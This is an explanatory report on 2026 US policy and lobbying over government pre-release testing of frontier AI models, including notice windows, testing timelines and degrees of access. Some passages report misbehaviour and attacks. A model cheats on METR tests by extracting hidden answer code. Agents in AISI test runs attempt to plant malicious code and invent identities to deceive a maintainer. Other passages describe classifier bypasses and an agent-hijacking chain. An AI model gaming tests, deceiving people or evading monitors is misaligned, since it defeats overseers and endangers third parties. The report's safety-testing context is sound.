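# How AI developers lobby over government access to new models before release

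## What pre-release access and advance notice are, and who is involved

Pre-release access is a government's use of an AI model for testing before the company that built it releases it. Advance notice means only that the company tells the government a model is coming, without having to hand anything over. In the United States, both rest mainly on voluntary arrangements between officials and companies, and in the spring of 2026 the two sides disagreed about how much time such an arrangement should allow. Under a draft executive order (the May draft), the government would have asked for access of up to 90 days. CNN's Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to two people with knowledge of the talks. President Donald Trump was due to sign the May draft on May 21 but declined. Executive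 Order 14409 (the June order), which he signed on June 2, allows up to 30 days.

Companies and officials argue about the length of the period, which models the request covers, who does the testing and whether a company may refuse.

### Notice, access and approval

A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A frontier model is among the most capable when its developer builds it, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. Pre-deployment testing is any testing, by anyone, before a model's release. Developers do much of it themselves, and pre-release access lets a government run its own tests too. The notice window is the time between a government first receiving notice or access and the model's release.

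In this report, lobbying means any attempt to influence what officials decide, including a phone call to the president, a marked-up draft, a published policy paper or a campaign donation. American disclosure law uses a narrower definition.

Suppose that a developer called Northfield plans to release a model on October 1. On August 1 it writes to a government agency to say that the model exists, that it finds software flaws much better than its predecessor did, and that it will be out in two months. That letter is advance notice. On September 1 Northfield opens an account through which government testers can use the model, and for 30 days they do. That is access. (Northfield's notice window is therefore 61 days if one counts from the letter and 30 if one counts from the account, which is one reason why people who quote a number of days can talk past each other.)

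If the testers get the model to break into the kind of software that hospitals run, they tell Northfield. The company can then add safeguards, postpone the release, or go ahead on October 1 anyway, because it needs nobody's permission. If approval were required, the tests might be the same, but Northfield could not release the model until an agency agreed.

A licence can also be de facto. No law requires Northfield to wait for the government's approval, but its managers wait because they believe the government would otherwise cancel contracts or use some unrelated legal power against the company.

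### Orders, rules and statutes

How much a government can demand depends on the kind of legal text it relies on. Congress writes statutes, which can bind anyone they cover, including companies, and set penalties. An agency can write rules only within the powers a statute has given it, and normally only after publishing a draft and taking public comments. The president issues executive orders alone. These orders instruct the executive branch and can put duties on companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power.

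The June order cites no statute that would authorize it to compel developers. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critical essay on the order, argues that courts would have immediately blocked a compulsory permit scheme without such a statute. If that is right, the order's voluntary approach reflected a legal limit as much as a concession to industry. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, calling on developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with potential military uses. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term.

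### The government bodies

The American bodies that matter most are these:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, decides which models fall under the June order.
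- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps hospitals, utilities and the like to defend theirs.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from within the White House.
- The Treasury, responsible for the financial system, leads the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws and shares the job of designing the access procedure.
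- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, decides which sensitive technology may go abroad and on what terms.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Yet the June order mentions its parent, NIST, but not CAISI, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) pointed out. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had also had to take down its announcement of new testing agreements in May, while the White House worked on the order.

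The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Its page now uses a longer name, CAISSI for short, after an order of September 29, 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* describes the change.

### What section 3 of the June order asks for

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's full text in the Federal Register, deals mostly with defending government computers and prosecuting hackers. Section 3, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", covers access to models. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, which ended on August 1, to produce a way of measuring models and a procedure for reviewing them. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce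 Department (through NIST).

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of standard tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the others, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because only cyber ability counts, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

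Clause (b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", and has three parts. Under the first, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. This is the closest the order comes to advance notice, but it sets no timetable. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were working on would fall under the framework.

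Under the second part, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered a week would still comply. The period ends when the model is released to those partners, which may be well before its public release. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including limits on what the government may do with the model and whom it may tell.

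Under the third part, developers and the government together choose those trusted partners, which are organisations outside government that receive a covered model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and no limit on how long they may have the model before others do. Just Security interprets this to mean that a model could in principle remain available only to the partners indefinitely.

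Under clause (c), section 3 of the order cannot be read as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause does not forbid an agency from using a power it holds under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. This limit on the clause mattered later in June, when the administration restricted the release and export of particular models.

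Nearly all of this was already in the May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full. The draft's framework was also voluntary, and its clause (c) is identical. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* found one significant difference, the cut from 90 days to 30. Section 3 otherwise differs little between the two texts. The draft had the agencies consult NIST's director directly, while the signed order has them go through the Secretary of Commerce.

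The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. It sets no standard that a model must pass and no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the scheme could miss important models if major developers did not take part or if the agencies drew the criteria narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The agencies may have settled some of this in the procedure they completed by August 1 (the August framework), but the White House did not publish it.

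### Why an administration opposed to regulation issued it

Trump started his term by dismantling Biden's AI policy, and weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would belong to those who build, not those who worry about safety. Fifteen months into the term, the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributed the change to models that could find security flaws in software with extraordinary speed and precision.

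Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a closed group of companies, under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then matched its capabilities, while Chinese developers were some way behind. The government had been able to deal with one cautious company, but relying on one firm's restraint became much harder once a second developer had the same capabilities.

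Defenders need time with a new model, as well as information about it, because attackers can use the model to find the same software flaws. A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. If everyone gets a powerful model at once, attackers and defenders start looking for flaws at the same time, but defenders must also write a patch and get thousands of hospitals and banks to install it. Early access gives them a head start. This would explain why the June order covers only cyber capabilities and why it pairs government access with trusted partners and a clearinghouse for flaws.

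The order names no model and refers only to "new national security considerations", so the link to Mythos comes from reporting, but the reports agree. Gold and Holmes also date the end of the hands-off approach to the unveiling of Mythos, and the order's narrow scope fits that account. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had also urged the president to sign the May draft and asked for further oversight beyond it.

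About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. White House officials still briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating, partly to head off more drastic measures.

The administration remained wary of regulation. Trump said he shelved the May draft because it might get in the way of America's lead over China, and the order that replaced it opens by condemning "overly burdensome regulation".

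### Timeline

- July 2023: Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies make voluntary AI safety commitments to the Biden White House; the month comes from gentic.news.
- September 2023: Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and five more companies join a second round, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.
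- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- June 3, 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that the AI Safety Institute will become CAISI, as Carvao (2025) recorded the next day.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson adds that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
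- May 21, 2026: Trump declines to sign the May draft.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the June order.
- June 2026: The administration orders Anthropic to shut down its model Fable 5, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.
- June 26, 2026: OpenAI confirms that, under pressure from the administration, it will at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government has vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).
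- August 3, 2026: The White House announces that it has completed the August framework on time, and does not publish it.
- August 4, 2026: Officials go through the framework with companies. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Trump also signs the order replacing the term "artificial intelligence".
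- October 4, 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.
- October 13, 2026: The August framework is still unpublished, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes.
- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports that a White House office has asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

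## How long the notice window lasts and what it is counted from

A full description of a notice window includes the number of days, the event that starts the count and the event that ends it. For Northfield, the invented developer from the previous section, the window was either 61 days or 30, depending on which event started the count. Changing the event that ends the count can matter just as much.

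### The event that ends the window

The June order counts its 30 days back from the model's planned release to trusted partners, as the May draft did with its 90. Much of the press counted from the public release instead. Axios, describing a draft before it leaked, wrote that developers would share models "at least 90 days before public release", which also turned a maximum into a minimum. The Information reported the maximum correctly but also counted from the public release. After the signing, Fortune (2026) described vetting for up to a month before public release, and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues for the law firm Fenwick, said much the same. The Washington Times (2026) reported the draft correctly in May, and its report on the signed order (The Washington Times, 2026) also counted from the release to trusted partners.

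Suppose that Northfield gives the government access on September 1 for the full 30 days. Under the order's wording, the partners get the model on October 1, and the public waits until their head start ends. A three-week head start would put the public launch on October 22, 51 days after the government got access. If the window instead ended at public release, anyone could use the model on October 1. The two readings give the same date only if the partners get no head start. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so nobody can work out a public launch date from the 30 days alone.

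OpenAI ran into this with GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the "bad news" that only a small group of partners would get access. By July 8, twelve days later, the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order's 30-day limit does not apply to that wait, because all of it came after the release to partners. The agencies had not yet finished the August framework, so the episode did not test its rules, but nothing in the order would have prevented the same wait under them.

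### The event that starts it

The order does not specify when the 30 days begin. It also sets no deadline for officials to tell a developer whether its model is covered. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, quotes Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, pointing out this missing deadline. The government also has no deadline for giving its views on the choice of partners. If officials took ten days to answer Northfield, and the company waited for the answer before it opened the testers' account, its 30 days would in effect become 40.

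De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that GPT-5.6 showed it was unclear when the notice window starts, what would justify extending it, and what happens when it ends. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government names its legal authority for objecting. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer can formally release a model without that rule. The rule would matter most to a company that hesitates to release anything without the government's approval.

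The August framework may have settled some of this. According to people who spoke to Axios, officials who went through it with companies on August 4 encouraged them to hand over models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. That advice is hard to reconcile with a long partners' stage, since a model that still faces a month of government testing and several weeks with partners is not close to public release. Late delivery lets testers work on nearly the same model that customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to act on the findings. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot check what event it counts the notice window from.

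Developers have to plan around the uncertainty. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

### Where the 90, 14 and 30 days come from

The 90-day window in the leaked May draft was meant to give the Pentagon time to examine models with strong hacking skills, secure its own systems and warn other organisations about flaws, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, which relied on press accounts of the draft.

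The 14-day figure is harder to trace to a particular company. Gold and Holmes did not name the companies that preferred the shorter period. ITPro repeated the figure, crediting CNN, and named no company either. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, attributes the push for 14 days only to "some industry officials".

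OpenAI and Anthropic were both in the talks, but that doesn't show that either made the request. Fortune (2026) reported on May 22, when the draft allowed 90 days, that both had indicated support for the voluntary vetting system, though either could have supported the system while asking to change the length of the window. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies warned the White House that a 90-day review would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry, but it doesn't name the companies either.

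Outside the companies, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Kevin Frazier proposed a similar window in May. They suggested that developers give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities "a few weeks" before public release, a proposal the James Madison Institute described with approval. Their window was shorter than the June order's. It would also have ended at public release, so the difference is larger if partners get any head start under the order.

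The order does not explain why it sets the period at 30 days. The best-known explanation came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reported that on the day of the signing he called the change from 90 days a "game changer", because developers could now comply "without delaying new model releases". A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter period. His claim depends on how developers prepare a launch, so one can compare it with the dates on which they have given models to testers.

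### The case for a short window, and the replies

Advocates of a short window argue that models lose value quickly. A model earns most while it is among the best on offer, and a developer that waits three months may be launching something that its own next model is about to replace. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, which broadly welcomed the order, approved of the cut on the grounds that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. Hayes and colleagues also warned businesses that even the 30-day review could delay their access to new capabilities. The counterargument is that a window costs money only to the extent that it delays the launch. If government testers work while the developer runs its own final checks, that part of the window costs nothing.

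A developer in the lead also worries that rivals will catch up while its model is under review. The worry is well founded if only that developer has to wait, but if every American frontier developer goes through the same review, each launches later by about the same amount and their order hardly changes. Developers of open models could still gain on the leaders, because the August framework leaves such models out. So could many companies with less advanced systems, which will probably fall outside the framework as well, according to Axios.

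Foreign developers face no American wait, and Gizmodo reported that Sacks told Trump on the eve of the planned signing that federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge. Trump then gave much the same reason for not going ahead. But the delay would end America's lead only if a Chinese developer matched the waiting model during the added weeks. If every American model came out 60 days later than it otherwise would, the lead would shrink by 60 days in total, not by another 60 with each model. The order does not stop a developer from using the model in-house during the wait, so work on its successor can continue. And if a foreign model with the same hacking skills is a few months away, banks and hospitals have more reason to start patching before it arrives.

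The most practical objection to 90 days is that the final model does not exist yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of those models, describes taking "snapshots" at various points in training. A snapshot from three months before launch may be much weaker than the product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw such a change in May 2026, only a month after the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer snapshot of the model completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Tests of the earlier version would have made the newer one seem safer than it was.

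That result supports testing again near the end but gives little reason to start late. Testers can prepare on early snapshots and then repeat the important tests on the last one. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4o in 2024. Its outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to a series of snapshots starting in early March, about two and a half months before the launch on May 13. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, takes these dates from OpenAI's system card. Starting early does require the developer to keep supplying new versions and testers to repeat work.

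### What more time would buy

Thorough testing takes about a month by evaluators' and regulators' written standards. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems (both quoted by miclchen). Twenty business days are four calendar weeks, which fit into a 30-day window if the testers' access works from the first day. A 14-day window holds ten business days, half that period.

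Patching takes longer still. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) mentions thousands of "high-severity" flaws that Mythos reportedly exposed. The time needed to patch flaws is the best argument for 90 days, but it supports giving more time to defenders, most of whom are outside the government. A hospital can't act on a flaw until it learns of it, through the order's clearinghouse or as a trusted partner, and partners get the model only after the government's period ends. So 30 days of government access followed by 60 days of partner access would probably protect more hospitals than 90 days of government access alone, with the public launch after 90 days in both cases.

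Some problems come to light only after release, however long the window. After Fable 5 came out, a report from Amazon described a way to bypass one of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI's researchers ran tests. Anthropic adds that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. More days of testing might have caught the problem, but so might a wider group of testers, since another company found it.

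Ball doubted that the notice window would help, asking in a comment on the signed order what the intelligence community would do in 30 days to make models safer. Testers cannot retrain a model, but its developer can change the safeguards around it. AISI's earlier tests led Anthropic to change its defences, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Developers need time to make such changes between receiving the results and launching the model, which is a reason not to let testing fill the whole window.

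### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days, submits each one for review, and always uses the whole window. Its own final checks take 30 days and can run alongside the government's. The developer is 120 days ahead of its rivals.

The average number of models under review is the length of the window divided by the average time between releases (Little's law). The added delay is the window minus the 30 days of checks, or zero if the checks take longer than the window.

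| Window | Models under review, on average | Added delay | Window as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.23 | 0 days | 12% |
| 30 days | 0.5 | 0 days | 25% |
| 90 days | 1.5 | 60 days | 75% |

An average of 1.5 means the developer has two models in review half the time and one the other half. Government testers would always have at least one of its models, along with models from other developers.

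The last column overstates how much of its lead the developer loses. The lead shrinks only by the added delay, which is zero for the two shorter windows and 60 of 120 days for the longest. If rivals wait just as long, the developer loses none of its lead over them, even with the longest window.

The 14-day and 30-day windows add no delay almost entirely because the developer's own 30 days of checks run at the same time. With only 10 days of checks, the 14-, 30- and 90-day windows would add 4, 20 and 80 days. If the developer had to finish its checks before handing the model over, they would add 14, 30 and 90 days. If officials took ten days to decide whether the model was covered, and the 30-day window started only then, it would delay the launch by ten days even under the original assumptions. How often the developer releases models affects only how many reviews are going on at once, not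 the length of these delays.

Sixty days between releases is about right for OpenAI's main models in 2026. It released GPT-5.5 in April, after outside testers finished with it on April 9, and GPT-5.6 on June 26, so the gap was between 57 and 78 days. Anthropic was faster. It released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and Fable 5 on June 9, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June system card, mentions similar cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. That makes at least four new models in 124 days, or one every 31 days. If every model were reviewed at that pace, Anthropic would have an average of 0.45, 0.97 and 2.9 models in review at any one time under the three windows.

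Officials may never review that many releases. According to NewsBusters, Sacks wrote that the order was meant for a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for an update such as the one from Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The pace was slower within Anthropic's top line, where Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by 84 days, going by the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model. That is still less than 90 days, so the remark about product cycles holds for all these releases.

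The 120-day lead is the most generous assumption. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and GPT-5.5, which matched it, came out the same month. An added 60-day delay would erase a lead of three or four weeks unless the rival had to wait too. This helps explain why a developer might accept a long window that binds everyone but resist one that a competitor could ignore.

### How many days testers have had

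Developers have given outside testers much less than 90 days, and usually less than 30. miclchen collected the public figures up to April 2026 from system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only some entries by hand. The table shows the figures for 2025 and 2026, plus one later case. METR and Apollo Research are independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

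| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
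| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None |

CAISI, the American government's own tester, had one week with each of the two models that have a figure in the table. For Opus 4.5, that week included at least two or three days of red-teaming. The companies that argued for 14 days were resisting a much larger increase, but even that would have doubled CAISI's time. The June order's maximum would have roughly quadrupled it. This comparison rests on very few cases, all from Anthropic, because developers and testers seldom publish the number of days. The government may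 have had longer with other models.

The last row covers Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic declined to let AISI test before its launch on September 1, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*, whose report Ticong summarises. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access. When the window depends on the developer's goodwill, one government can therefore get no time at all while another keeps its access.

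Apollo's work on Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of testers running out of time. Apollo received one version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26, and the model launched on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic itself described the arrangements for testing Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

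Other gaps had little to do with how much time evaluators had. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, the longest documented period among recent models, but still did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intends) or how people could misuse it. METR described these limits in its report as a matter of scope.

METR (2026) concluded that it had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated on the tests. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success,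 which is far beyond what the tests can reliably measure. METR also warned that later models might learn to evade the developer's monitoring, and that testers cannot rule this out in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several organisations could not fully evaluate the public version of Fable 5 because Anthropic's filters blocked some of their test questions and sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. A longer window would have helped Apollo, but it would have done little for these organisations, which needed a version of the model without the filters.

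### Whether 30 days delays a launch

The same records help test Sacks's claim that developers can comply without delaying releases. GPT-5 reached METR 28 days before launch. AISI's testing of Opus 4.5 began 11 days before launch, Apollo got its first version of Opus 4.6 12 days before, and AISI got Sonnet 4.5 a week before. If those were the first days on which a version worth testing existed, a 30-day window would have delayed GPT-5 by two days and the three Claude models by 18 to 23 days. Any head start for partners would have added to the delay.

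But the dates show only when developers chose to share a model. Anthropic may have had a nearly finished Opus 4.6 for weeks before Apollo saw it, in which case an earlier handover would have been little burden. Only the developers know how long their models sit nearly finished, and without that information Sacks's claim is plausible for OpenAI's GPT-5 and unproven for Anthropic's models.

The claim is also true in one sense whatever the dates, because a developer may offer less than the maximum, though the same was true of the 90 days in the May draft. Cutting the maximum matters if officials come to expect the full period and companies feel unable to offer less.

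## What the government receives, who tests it and who else gets early access

How much a government tester can learn from thirty days with a model depends on what the developer provides. It might be a letter, an ordinary account, a version without safeguards, a view of the model's reasoning or a copy of the model itself. Testers learn more from the later items in this list, but the developer also risks more by providing them.

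### Degrees of access

A written notice like Northfield's letter gives officials time to reserve staff and computers, but it doesn't let them check what the company claims about its model. The developer risks little, since rivals would learn only the launch date and what the model does well if the letter leaked.

Testers with ordinary access use the model through an interface, sending it tasks and reading its answers as a customer would. They can find out whether the product's safeguards hold, but not how capable the model is without them. If it doesn't attack a copy of a hospital's software when asked, it may lack the skill, or a filter may have stopped it. The organisations that struggled to evaluate the public version of Fable 5 had this problem. The developer mainly worries that someone who gets hold of the account will collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. The model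 runs on the company's computers, so its staff can usually see the testers' questions, which an intelligence agency may not want them to see.

Testing models with reduced safeguards removes much of the doubt about what they can do. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the British institute "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed, and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards for tests on biological misuse. OpenAI also turned off particular protections so that testers could probe parts of the safeguards separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar range, from completely unprotected models to fully guarded ones. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine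 it against increasingly strong defences.

A developer that hands over an unprotected model depends on the tester's security as well as its own. A thief who stole a login to that version would get what the safeguards are meant to withhold. The tests can also go wrong without a theft. Ticong reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs after it had enabled internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and made up identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

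Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who can read these steps may see that a model found a flaw and left it out of its answer, or that it recognised the task as a test, though the text can also omit things that influenced the answer. Full reasoning is a trade secret for the developer because a rival could use it to train a model. In the narrower example OpenAI has published, it let AISI read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which are separate models that check for misuse, so that testers could find weak points faster. Anthropic gave testers its classifier scores, the ratings its filters assign to a piece of text. Testers can change the wording and watch the score fall until they find a phrasing that gets through, but a thief with access to the scores could use the same method.

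A government that receives a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, has the model itself. Officials could run it on a classified network, ask it questions the company never sees, study its internal workings and retrain it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. But the developer can't recall a copied file the way it can close an account, and anyone who stole the file would have the product of the whole training run.

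CAISI and the developers don't mention handing over model parameters in their published descriptions, but the government may want to rely less on the companies. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier reviews had involved "a lot of hand holding" by developers, and that the government now felt ready for them to "just give us your tool". That could mean a copy of the parameters or an unrestricted account.

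The June order is about hacking ability, so a useful test probably requires at least a model with reduced safeguards. The argument for deeper access is that testers find more flaws. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) credits its results partly to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. But OpenAI points out that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach without the same tools and information.

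### What developers agreed with CAISI

The first American agreements date from August 29, 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. Each memorandum provided for the institute to have access to "major new models" before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

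The two companies described the results on the same day in September 2025. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, CAISI and AISI tested several versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters meant to catch attempts to get round a model's rules. Testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

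CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws. They then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it made these attacks on the released version. The best-documented American success therefore came from testing after release. The 2024 agreements provide for such testing, but section 3 of the June order does not.

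The companies wrote these accounts and wanted to present the partnership well. But the accounts describe specific failures of the companies' own products, which makes them more believable than general praise.

CAISI renegotiated its existing agreements before announcing new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

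The purpose also shifted, from mostly safety research in the 2024 announcement to national security in the 2026 one, which lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among its aims and doesn't mention the British institute. Neither announcement sets a minimum number of days, a penalty for holding a model back or any terms on intellectual property.

### One technical body or several agencies

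A developer that deals only with CAISI negotiates one set of terms and talks to people whose job is measurement. Each additional agency adds staff who could leak information and systems that hackers could break into. If six agencies each had an independent 1% chance of a leak during a review, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. CAISI also depends on developers' goodwill for access, so developers may be more comfortable with it than with an agency that has powers of its own.

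*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the head of an intelligence agency, the NSA, decides whether the June order covers a model, not a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA also spies on foreign networks and can use unpatched flaws to do so. A developer could reasonably fear that the agency would keep a flaw secret, or use the model for its own spying, instead of helping to fix the software.

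One argument for involving security agencies is that they know things about real attacks that a standards body doesn't. Anthropic has praised governments' expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, and CAISI already brings in such specialists through its taskforce. Developers can acknowledge the NSA's expertise and still prefer to give the government access through CAISI.

The May draft gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, work that CISA and NIST usually lead. A tech industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* said it was unclear why the Treasury was involved and "what is their substantive expertise in this area". The objection comes from one anonymous source, so it is unclear how many developers agreed.

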